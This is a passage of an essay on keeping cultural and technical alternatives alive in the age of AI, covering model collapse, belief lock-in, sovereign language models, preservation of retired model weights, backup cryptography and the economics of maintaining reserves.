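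Fresh human text is the best-supported remedy for collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models learn only from synthetic text, and that adding real data in each generation reduces it. In the local custom example, if ten of every hundred texts came from the original human collection, a lost custom would reappear in about one round in ten.

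Researchers disagree about how much synthetic text is safe to train on. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a suitable mix of natural and synthetic text could improve a large model, though it also found signs of collapse with synthetic textbooks. Some of the disagreement comes from people using "model collapse" for several different failures. On present evidence, collapse looks avoidable for developers who keep a good supply of human text, so later generations have a reason to want an archive of what people wrote before AI.

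### Beliefs that people and models confirm for each other

Even a model that never trains on synthetic text learns from people influenced by earlier models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could leave a whole population confident of something false.

In their mathematical model, each person gathers evidence about some unknown quantity and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person then adds to their own evidence. The mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent, when it partly consists of what that person told it. People therefore count their own beliefs twice, pass the extra confidence back to the AI, and receive it again with everyone else's. The strength of this loop is:

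Strength = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ (lambda) is how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. A trust value of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own.

If the loop's strength is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth. Above 1, borrowed confidence multiplies with each pass through the loop, while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so chance errors in the earliest evidence outweigh anything people learn later. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in each direction, the strength is 4, well above that threshold.

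The formula partly supports having several AIs. If five AIs each served 20 of those people and each learned only from its own group, the strength of each loop would be 20 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8, and all five groups would find the truth. The advantage would disappear if the AIs learned from one another.

However, the danger depends on the AI adding up people's confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the strength would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves.

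Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote, and found that it fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three model updates they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

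They call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops happened. An update changes many things about a model besides what it has learned from recent users, so even a clear drop would not show that the loop caused it.

Personal assistants might keep people's writing more varied. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt to an assistant and finds that they can settle into separate styles if each has their own assistant. But in the lock-in model, even one person and an AI can mislead each other, so personal assistants could lead people into many different mistakes. Later generations might still prefer that to one shared mistake, because somebody would probably be right.

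### Smaller languages

A shared model serves some languages much better than others, though the gap is closing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correctly answered 85.5 per cent of the questions in a standard knowledge test in English, 73 per cent in Bengali and 62 per cent in Telugu. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored about 89 per cent in Bengali and 81 per cent in Yoruba, compared with 91 per cent in Spanish. Such tests cover a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. They also tend to consist of translated American exam questions, so a model can score well in Yoruba even if it answers questions about Yoruba life poorly.

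A model that is fluent in a language may still bring assumptions from English. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that models trained and tested in Arabic keep a Western bias. *Having Beer after Prayer?*, a 2024 paper on the subject by Tarek Naous and colleagues, takes its title from models that suggested alcohol when completing an Arabic sentence about going for a drink after evening prayers. Chris Wendler and colleagues found a possible reason the same year. When Llama 2 processed a prompt in another language, its middle layers often favoured the English word before its last layers produced the right one.

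In the experiment with Indian and American writers, GPT-4o had information about Indian culture but made Western suggestions by default. It switched to Indian suggestions once somebody had typed something Indian, so the default matters most to people who accept the first suggestion.

Translation can also bring a small language into wider use. In 2024 Google used AI to add 110 languages to its translation service, about a quarter of them African. Speakers of the added languages can now read much more without learning English, and people elsewhere can read what they write. If translation lets young people work or study in a small language, it may help the language more than the models' biases harm it.

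Bad translations can become training text for the next model. MIT Technology Review reported that Wikipedia's language committee agreed in 2025 to close the Greenlandic edition, where people who did not speak the language had used AI tools to produce articles that were often nonsense. A few hundred bad articles would make no difference to English, but they could be a large part of what a model has to learn from in Greenlandic, which has fewer than 60,000 speakers.

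## National and regional AI models as a means of cultural pluralism

A language with 60,000 speakers is a tiny market for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so some governments and universities pay for their own models. They often call this sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state or region builds or controls to avoid depending on foreign providers.

### Four aims under one name

People who call for sovereign AI may want any of four things. The first is security of supply, meaning AI that no foreign government or company can switch off. The second is industrial policy that supports domestic companies and jobs. The third is legal control, so that a country's own courts and regulators can reach the system and the data people put into it. The fourth is the survival of a language or a way of thinking.

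Only the last of these aims rests directly on cultural pluralism. A country could achieve the other three with a model that wrote only in English, and a foreign company could help a language survive by offering a model that works well in it.

Real projects usually mix the aims. Park (2026) writes in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fear of losing access to foreign models sped up the government's push to control the AI that defends critical infrastructure. That concern is about security of supply and doesn't depend on Korea having its own language. India's programme, worth about $1.14 billion, is harder to classify. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes it as paying for national computing power while private firms develop tools such as Bhashini, a translation platform for the country's many languages.

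Of the four, culture is the best selling point. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia sells chips to governments that pursue sovereign AI, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that the company also applies the "sovereign" label to multilingual models it has fine-tuned.

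### The argument from cultural diversity

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* in 2001. In its first article they called cultural diversity "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature", and described it as a common heritage to be affirmed for the benefit of present and future generations. Getting from there to national AI models takes three steps:

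1. Later generations should inherit many cultures.
2. AI that everybody shares pushes people towards a few of them.
3. A model built within a culture resists this better than a global model would.

Governments have accepted the first step, at least on paper. The second has some support from the experiment in which GPT-4o made Indians write more like Americans. The third, an empirical claim about particular models, looks the weakest.

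The comparison with biodiversity also has limits. One grass species can make up for the loss of another in a drought, but a thriving Thai literature doesn't make up for the loss of Basque literature to Basque speakers. And unlike an organism, which belongs to one species, a person can belong to several cultures. Someone can speak Basque at home and English at work, so a global model needn't displace a small language.

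*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) compares AI's effect on cultures to a forestry example from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Eighteenth-century German foresters planted timber trees in neat rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose and other countries copied the method, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease. The damage took several generations to become visible. The example shows why good early results from AI would be poor evidence that it won't harm cultures, although it doesn't show that AI will.

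The philosopher Yuk Hui calls for "technodiversity", a variety of technological paths that develop from different cosmologies, or views of how the world is ordered. One of his examples is Chinese medicine, which describes the body using ideas, such as yin and yang, that Chinese philosophers also applied to the universe. By this standard, teaching an ordinary language model about Diwali adds local content but does not create a new technical tradition.

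The clearest differences between national and regional AI projects so far may be in who controls the technology. It is hard to say what a distinctly Thai or Swiss way of building AI would be. In 2022 MIT Technology Review described how Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, had collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. The software was ordinary deep learning, but Te Hiku Media regards itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner, and lets others use it only for projects that benefit Māori people.

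### Four projects

Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe its successor and call pluralism "a founding goal". AI Singapore, a government programme, adapts models to Southeast Asian languages, most recently in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). South Korea is running a contest between companies to build a national model. *Latxa* (2024) presents a model for Basque, a minority language in Spain and France.

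| | Apertus | SEA-LION v4.8 | South Korea's contest | Latxa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Swiss public institutions | Singapore's government | The government, with private partners | Public research bodies |
| Starting point | From scratch | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | From scratch, as a condition of entry | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Languages | 1,811 at first, 149 in later training | Seven tested, others in training | Mainly Korean and English | Basque |
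| Openness | Weights, data, code, methods and values | Weights and some data | Weights of several entries | Weights, data and tests |
| Performance | Strong among fully open models, well behind commercial ones | 63.4 on regional tests, against 49.3 for its base | 31 to 37 on a general index | Ahead of earlier open models in Basque |
| Status | Version 2.0 due in 2027 | Released in September 2026 | Three teams left, two finalists due in February | Moved to newer base models |

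South Korea's project has changed direction most. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that it began in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading models. In August 2026 the government eliminated the start-up Motif despite its having the best benchmark result. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The three remaining competitors thus reached only 66 to 79 per cent of Motif's score, and would be further behind any foreign model that scored higher than Motif.

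In March 2027 the government plans to start a separate and much larger programme to compete with the leading Chinese open models. It will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won (83 per cent) is for Nvidia chips and the rest is for training data. The older project will focus on particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes doubts about how the two will divide the work. Neither plan seems to have much to do with preserving a way of thinking.

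Chile has both a regional model and a foreign supplier. According to Linna's *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT* (2026), developers there created the model to counter linguistic bias and cultural gaps in existing models. They reportedly started from one of Meta's Llama models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Chile's government to support AI in public administration and train civil servants. The two projects have different aims and don't conflict, but if officials do their daily writing with OpenAI's models, those models' tendencies will reach far more Chileans than Latam-GPT's.

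### A new model or a new label

A national model fine-tuned from a foreign one may add little diversity beyond a new name. Checking this requires examining the model's components, as with the ten companies that all fine-tuned the same open-weight model.

SEA-LION v4.8 depends heavily on Nvidia. AI Singapore started from Nvidia's original weights and kept its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads). A larger Nvidia model acted as the teacher, scoring the new model's answers during training, and AI Singapore then merged the result with another Nvidia model. For the larger version, the continued training on regional text took less than eight days on 32 chips and used 33.5 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the first Apertus.

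The extra training still made the larger model considerably more useful to Burmese and Tamil speakers. Its overall score rose from 5 to 31 in Burmese and from 22 to 56 in Tamil. On questions about culture, its score rose from 0 to 38 in Burmese and from 19 to 47 in Tamil. But the training may do little to reduce the risk of models failing together, because a fault in Nvidia's base model could easily survive eight days of it.

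A foreign component, such as the borrowed tokenizer, can limit what local data achieves. In AI Singapore's tests on the smaller model, this tokenizer split Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION's tokenizer did. Even with more Khmer training data, a Khmer document would still fill about five times as much of the model's context window and take roughly five times as much computation to process.

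However, SEA-LION isn't tied to Nvidia. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists earlier versions that started from models by Meta, Google and Alibaba, and AI Singapore has also adapted Apertus. Each version depends on one supplier, but the team has shown it can switch, which gives it some protection against lock-in.

Apertus passes the test more convincingly. Its developers trained their own weights, chose their own data and wrote a charter of values to guide the model's behaviour. They also excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when that text came from older collections. But Apertus is an ordinary transformer that learned largely from public web text, so it may share many mistakes with other language models. SEA-LION v4.8 is less independent but more unusual in design, because it builds on an Nvidia model that combines transformer layers with Mamba layers.

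Apertus was pretrained on text in 1,811 languages, but its developers used only 149 of them, about 8 per cent, to train it to follow requests. It is probably not a useful assistant in most of the others.

South Korea's government tried to prevent diversity in name only by requiring contestants to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, after finding that part of its model came from Alibaba's Qwen. This rule protects independence, but it can make a model worse for its users. AI Singapore would have failed the same test, and Burmese speakers would have lost the improvement its model gave them.

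### Official cultures and minorities

A government that pays for a model can decide which version of the national culture the model favours. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Milder pressure could have a large effect too if one state-backed model became the default in every school and office. 윤 (2026), in *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*, reported that South Korea planned a free AI service for all its citizens by the end of the year. The plan shows how quickly a government could give everyone the same model, though nothing in it suggests an official culture.

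National models could therefore protect differences between countries while reducing differences within them. Suppose two countries each have two styles of writing, and each of the four styles accounts for a quarter of all text. With the distance between each pair of styles set to 1, Stirling's diversity index is 0.375. If each country's model leads everyone there to adopt one of its two styles, the index falls to 0.25. If a single global model leads everyone in both countries to adopt the same style, it falls to zero.

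UNESCO's members agreed in their 2001 declaration that nobody may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights, and they gave particular attention to minorities and indigenous peoples. In practice, publishing a model's weights and values, as Xu and colleagues do, lets citizens see its makers' choices and change them. This helps people less if they lack the skills to alter a model or live where doing so is illegal.

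Minorities may lose out even when nobody intends it, because a national or regional project naturally starts with its biggest languages. When AI Singapore mixed the text for SEA-LION's continued training, it gave Indonesian instruction data a sampling weight of 10 and Javanese translations a weight of 0.25, although tens of millions of people speak Javanese. Its main results cover seven languages but not Javanese, so readers can't tell from them whether the model improved in Javanese.

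A variety of a widely spoken language can also be in the minority. Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Portugal, so a model trained on whatever Portuguese text is available will mostly learn Brazilian usage. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model specifically for European Portuguese.

The Basque and Māori projects suggest that a minority can build its own AI models without waiting for a national government. Latxa's developers continued training Llama 2 on about 10 billion tokens, including some English text to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. They could afford this only because Meta had published the weights. A strict rule against foreign base models would hurt small groups most, since they are the least able to train a model from scratch.

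### Whether speakers would do better with a global model

Speakers of a language may prefer a foreign model if it knows more about their country than the local one does. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested this with questions from naturalisation tests, school exams and similar sources. They compared ten models in six languages:

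| Questions about | Local model | Score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its home subject, and not by much. The Thai comparison is uneven because that model is very small and its developers had adapted it from Llama. The Korean model, HyperClovaX, scored about 14 points higher than the large French and Chinese models, so local training may well have helped, though not enough to match the best American model of the time.

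All these models are now old, and exams measure knowledge more than habits. The danger that matters for pluralism is that a model could answer every question about Thailand correctly and still steer Thai writers towards American phrasing, as GPT-4o did with Indian writers.

Chae and colleagues also found that developers of sovereign models often neglected basic safety measures. A small team that spends its limited money on cultural knowledge may have little left for preventing misuse.

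Local models may also go unused. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times in a year, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, by the Zurich digital agency Liip, gives one reason. Liip scored how well answers to real users' questions kept to the available sources, and Apertus 1.5 got 0.56 to 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The two systems answered different questions and differed in more than the model, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

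A model can be useful without matching the leading models at everything. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that the project does not aim to compete with frontier models. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) found that small models could match a national public agency's commercial chatbot on well-defined tasks. These are good arguments for legal control and security of supply, but they support cultural pluralism less directly, because a translation tool in a migration office has little influence on how people think.

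If the only aim is to serve today's speakers well, giving good local data to a global company may often be the best use of the money. But the company then decides how to use the data and whether to keep supporting the language. Publishing the data lets a global company improve its model and leaves others free to build their own, although it gives up the kind of control that Te Hiku Media wanted to keep.

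### What should outlast the model

An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version of Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Later generations will not want to use it, so a national project leaves them an inheritance only if something besides the model survives. The most useful things would be data, tests and tools, the right to use them, and trained people.

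Data may last longest, because a future system can learn from recordings and texts whatever its design. Good tests are almost as valuable. AI Singapore measures its models with SEA-HELM, a set of tests that native speakers help to plan and check. Filipino speakers helped design one part, which has questions about how to behave in situations that Filipinos might face. SEA-LION has already replaced its base model several times, and a foreign company could use SEA-HELM to find out how well its own model serves the region.

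People trained on a project can apply what they learned in fields its founders didn't plan for. *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다* (남, 2026) describes how companies that had dropped out of South Korea's contest were using what they learned in defence, shipbuilding and robotics. This is a return on public money, though it helps industry more than the Korean language. South Korea's new budget also favours chips, which will probably be obsolete within a decade, over investments that would last longer.

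Later generations can build on this work only if they have the right to use it. Apertus's licence lets anyone use and change it, even commercially, and its developers have published their training code and lists of their data. Latxa is built on Llama 2, so its developers had to accept Meta's licence terms. However, a team that uses only data it can publish has less to train on, and both AI Singapore and Artificialy think this makes the models somewhat weaker.

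By these standards, Apertus leaves the fullest inheritance of the four, and SEA-LION leaves a good deal despite its foreign base model. South Korea's contest leaves mainly skills, unless the government secures the right for others to reuse the training data it buys. The government could do this at little extra cost by writing the condition into the contracts before it spends the 800 billion won.

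## What keeps an unused alternative available

The right to reuse an old AI system is of little use if nobody can get it to work. An alternative can be available to different degrees, and each higher degree requires people to preserve more.

| Degree | What people have to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Papers describing the design and how to train it | Successors have to rediscover the idea |
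| Stored | Weights, code and training data, in several places | They have to build it again, perhaps without the data |
| Runnable | Suitable chips, or software that imitates them, and the right supporting programs | The files are intact but useless |
| Maintained | People who fix faults, update it and teach others | It runs, but with old security holes and outdated knowledge |
| Ready to take over | Spare capacity, compatible records, legal approval and practised users | It works, but switching takes months |

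Stored information can become unusable when the machines that read it stop working. In 1986 the BBC published a new Domesday survey of Britain on laser discs that needed a particular player and computer. By about 2000 the original Domesday Book of 1086 was still legible, but few of the machines for the discs still worked, and researchers had to write software that imitated them.

Skills are harder to recover. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, in 1989. About a decade later it needed more, but it had few records of the process and most of the staff had left. Engineers built a new plant, but the material kept coming out wrong. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers couldn't have written this down, because they hadn't known it mattered.

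The United States stopped making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, and later struggled to make it again because few records had been kept and most of the experienced staff had left. An AI paradigm probably depends on similar knowledge that can be lost. Someone who inherits a model's weights can run that model and adapt it a little, but training a new one also takes data, training code and people who remember which settings fail.

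### Seeds in vaults and seeds in fields

Plant breeders have long argued about whether to store old crop varieties or keep growing them. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in an Arctic mountainside in 2008, keeps duplicate seeds from collections around the world frozen at −18°C. The institutions that deposit the seeds still own them, and only they can take them out.

ICARDA was the first to do so. This research centre for dry-region farming kept its main collection near Aleppo in Syria, and had sent copies of most of its seeds to Svalbard before the civil war cut its staff off from the site. It withdrew about 38,000 samples in 2015 and more in 2017 and 2019. Its staff grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, rebuilt the collection there, and sent fresh seed back to the vault.

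The vault worked, but it supplied only the seeds. ICARDA still had scientists who knew the collection, land to plant it on and money for several seasons of work. If the centre had closed, the seeds would have been much less useful.

Frozen seeds also slowly die, so gene banks have to test samples and regrow them when too few germinate. Some plants, such as cocoa, have seeds that do not survive drying. A stored variety also stops adapting, while plants still grown in fields can keep adapting as the climate changes. Yves Vigouroux and colleagues compared pearl millet collected from the same villages in Niger in 1976 and 2003, and found that the later plants flowered earlier, which helps in a drier climate.

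Growing varieties in fields has the opposite weakness. Farmers keep a variety alive, along with the knowledge of how to grow it, only while it is worth their trouble, and one war or drought can end that. So the two methods work best together.

### Retired models

Software doesn't die in storage as seeds do, but the machines and programs needed to run it change. An archived model can therefore become hard to use even if its files are intact, just as the BBC's Domesday discs became hard to read when their players became obsolete.

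In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still committed the company to long-term preservation, but the company only hoped to make past models publicly available again.

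So the promise guarantees only storage. It also excludes experimental designs that never reached significant use, which are the ones someone looking for a different paradigm would most want. If the company failed, its creditors would decide whether to continue the storage.

The main obstacle to running a stored model is cost. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number. As a rough calculation, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing one copy costs about $480 a year. Just holding those weights in working memory takes 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, keeping them on all year costs $438,000, about 900 times as much as storage.

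A cheaper middle course is to restart old models from time to time, as a commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested. Another commenter thought a monthly run would need very little computing unless the supporting software was hard to install. At the prices above, running a model one day a month would cost $14,400 a year. A test run is also the best way to find out whether the software has become hard to install while someone still remembers how it worked. Models that could help make weapons would also need guarding, which could easily cost more than the chips.

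### A replacement for weakened cryptography

Cryptographers have gone further than most engineers in preparing replacements before they need them. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret over a public network and check who sent a message. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common older methods, so in 2016 America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers for methods that would resist one. The government approved the first three standards in August 2024, according to the log in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

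One of these, ML-KEM, is the main method for agreeing on secret keys. Its security rests on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup called HQC in case someone found a weakness in the lattices, but told organisations to keep moving to ML-KEM (NIST, 2025). HQC needs more computing power, which NIST accepted because HQC rests on error-correcting codes instead and so adds what Stirling calls disparity.

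On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the replacement was already in wide use, since most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM.

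NIST had prepared for quantum computers, and its work turned out to be useful against a different threat. If it had waited until December 2026 to ask for proposals, and taken as long as it did the first time, the standards would have arrived in about August 2034. AI might have shortened that, but people come to trust a new method mainly after it has survived years of attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, so anyone counting on HAWK as a spare would have needed another.

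Switching is slow even when a replacement is ready. Two computers can use a new method only if both support it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists network protocols, software libraries, hardware, certificate systems and applications, among other things, that may have to change. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive American systems to list every public-key algorithm they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

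Switching to new cryptography comes too late to protect secrets in encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA believes they are already collecting such messages, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The backup for ML-KEM is in a worse state. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a separate quantum attack on the kind of lattices that ML-KEM uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found the attack impractical because it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-KEM. But the reviewers expected someone to improve the attack soon, and could not say whether the improvements would matter in practice.

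People will want HQC, NIST's planned backup for key exchange, if the mathematics behind the main standard is broken. NIST had expected to publish a draft standard for HQC by about March 2026, but in October it still listed HQC as under development and had no plans for any other key-exchange backup, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies backed moving to NIST's standards as soon as possible. This is sensible because the older methods are in more danger, but it will leave much of the internet depending on one family of mathematics.

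SLH-DSA is a finished alternative to lattice-based digital signatures. Its signatures are several times larger, and as Bureaucracy Times points out, the NSA does not approve it for national security systems. Rules can therefore make an alternative unavailable even after it has been finished and tested.

CIRG recommends standardising more varied designs "even at some cost in efficiency". It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, ideally so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid keeps the second method in daily use. A hospital could get some of the same benefit by having its reserve AI read one scan in twenty. The staff would stay in practice with it, the records would stay compatible, and the hospital would learn how often the two systems make the same mistake.

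### When a reserve is worth its upkeep

A reserve is worth paying for if:

Yearly upkeep < yearly chance of need × chance that the reserve works × loss avoided if it does

Suppose a health service would lose £100 million for every month without a working diagnostic system, and would need 12 months to build a new one from nothing. A maintained reserve that could take over after two months would avoid £1 billion of losses. If the reserve has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the yearly chance of needing it is 1 per cent, it saves £9 million a year on average. That justifies spending £4 million a year on upkeep.

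The same sum can help to choose between degrees of availability:

| Reserve | Yearly upkeep | Months to take over | Chance it works | Average saving when needed | Best choice if the yearly chance of need is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | £0.1m | 9 | 50% | £150m | 0.07% to 0.33% |
| Runnable | £1m | 6 | 70% | £420m | 0.33% to 0.63% |
| Maintained | £4m | 2 | 90% | £900m | 0.63% to 2.5% |
| Ready | £10m | 0 | 95% | £1,140m | Above 2.5% |

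At a 1 per cent chance, making the reserve fully ready would cost another £6 million a year and save only another £2.4 million.

Nobody knows the yearly chance that the system will fail. Even 50 years without a failure would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance was below about 6 per cent, a range that includes every row of the table. Four years have passed since ChatGPT came out, and four years without a failure would rule out only chances above about 53 per cent. Both figures assume that the chance stays constant, which is unlikely while the technology keeps changing. The loss from a failure also grows as doctors forget how to manage without the system.

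People also tend to estimate the chance by adding up the dangers they can think of. In 2016, a list of threats to cryptography would have had quantum computers near the top and might not have included AI.

This uncertainty matters least for storage, which pays for itself in the example even if the need arises only once in 1,500 years.

For the more expensive degrees of availability, no figure for the next century is very reliable. But later generations can stop funding a maintained reserve at any time, while they can't easily restart one after its last engineer has died. This is a reason to maintain slightly more than the best estimate suggests, though not everything, since 20 such reserves would cost £80 million a year.

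### Who could keep it

A state can pay to maintain a reserve for decades, as Norway does with the Svalbard seed vault, and can require its own public services to use one. But a later government may want the money or the land for something else. In 2010 a Russian court cleared the way for housing at Pavlovsk, near St Petersburg, where scientists keep thousands of fruit and berry varieties as living plants. The government dropped the plan after protests from scientists around the world.

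Universities are well suited to preserving skills because they teach and often outlast governments. But their research money usually comes in grants that last a few years. If funders turn to a more fashionable subject, the last specialist in an old paradigm may retire without a successor.

Companies have the weights of their models and usually the only full record of how they trained them. They also have little reason to pay to preserve these, since the benefits will mostly go to others, and a takeover or bankruptcy could end any promise they make. To guard against this, a company could deposit the weights with a third party that releases them if the company fails, as some software firms already do with their source code.

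A foundation with an endowment depends least on yearly budgets. If it can spend 4 per cent of the endowment each year without running it down, £100 million would pay the reserve's annual cost of £4 million indefinitely. The Crop Trust supports seed collections in this way. But investments can do badly, and trustees can decide that another cause matters more.

Two keepers help most if each can restore what the other loses, as Svalbard and ICARDA did. If a single keeper has a 2 per cent chance of giving up each year, the reserve has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. With two independent keepers, and a year to replace a lost copy, the chance is about 96 per cent. A university and a foundation in the same country could both run out of money in one crisis, so the second keeper should probably be abroad.
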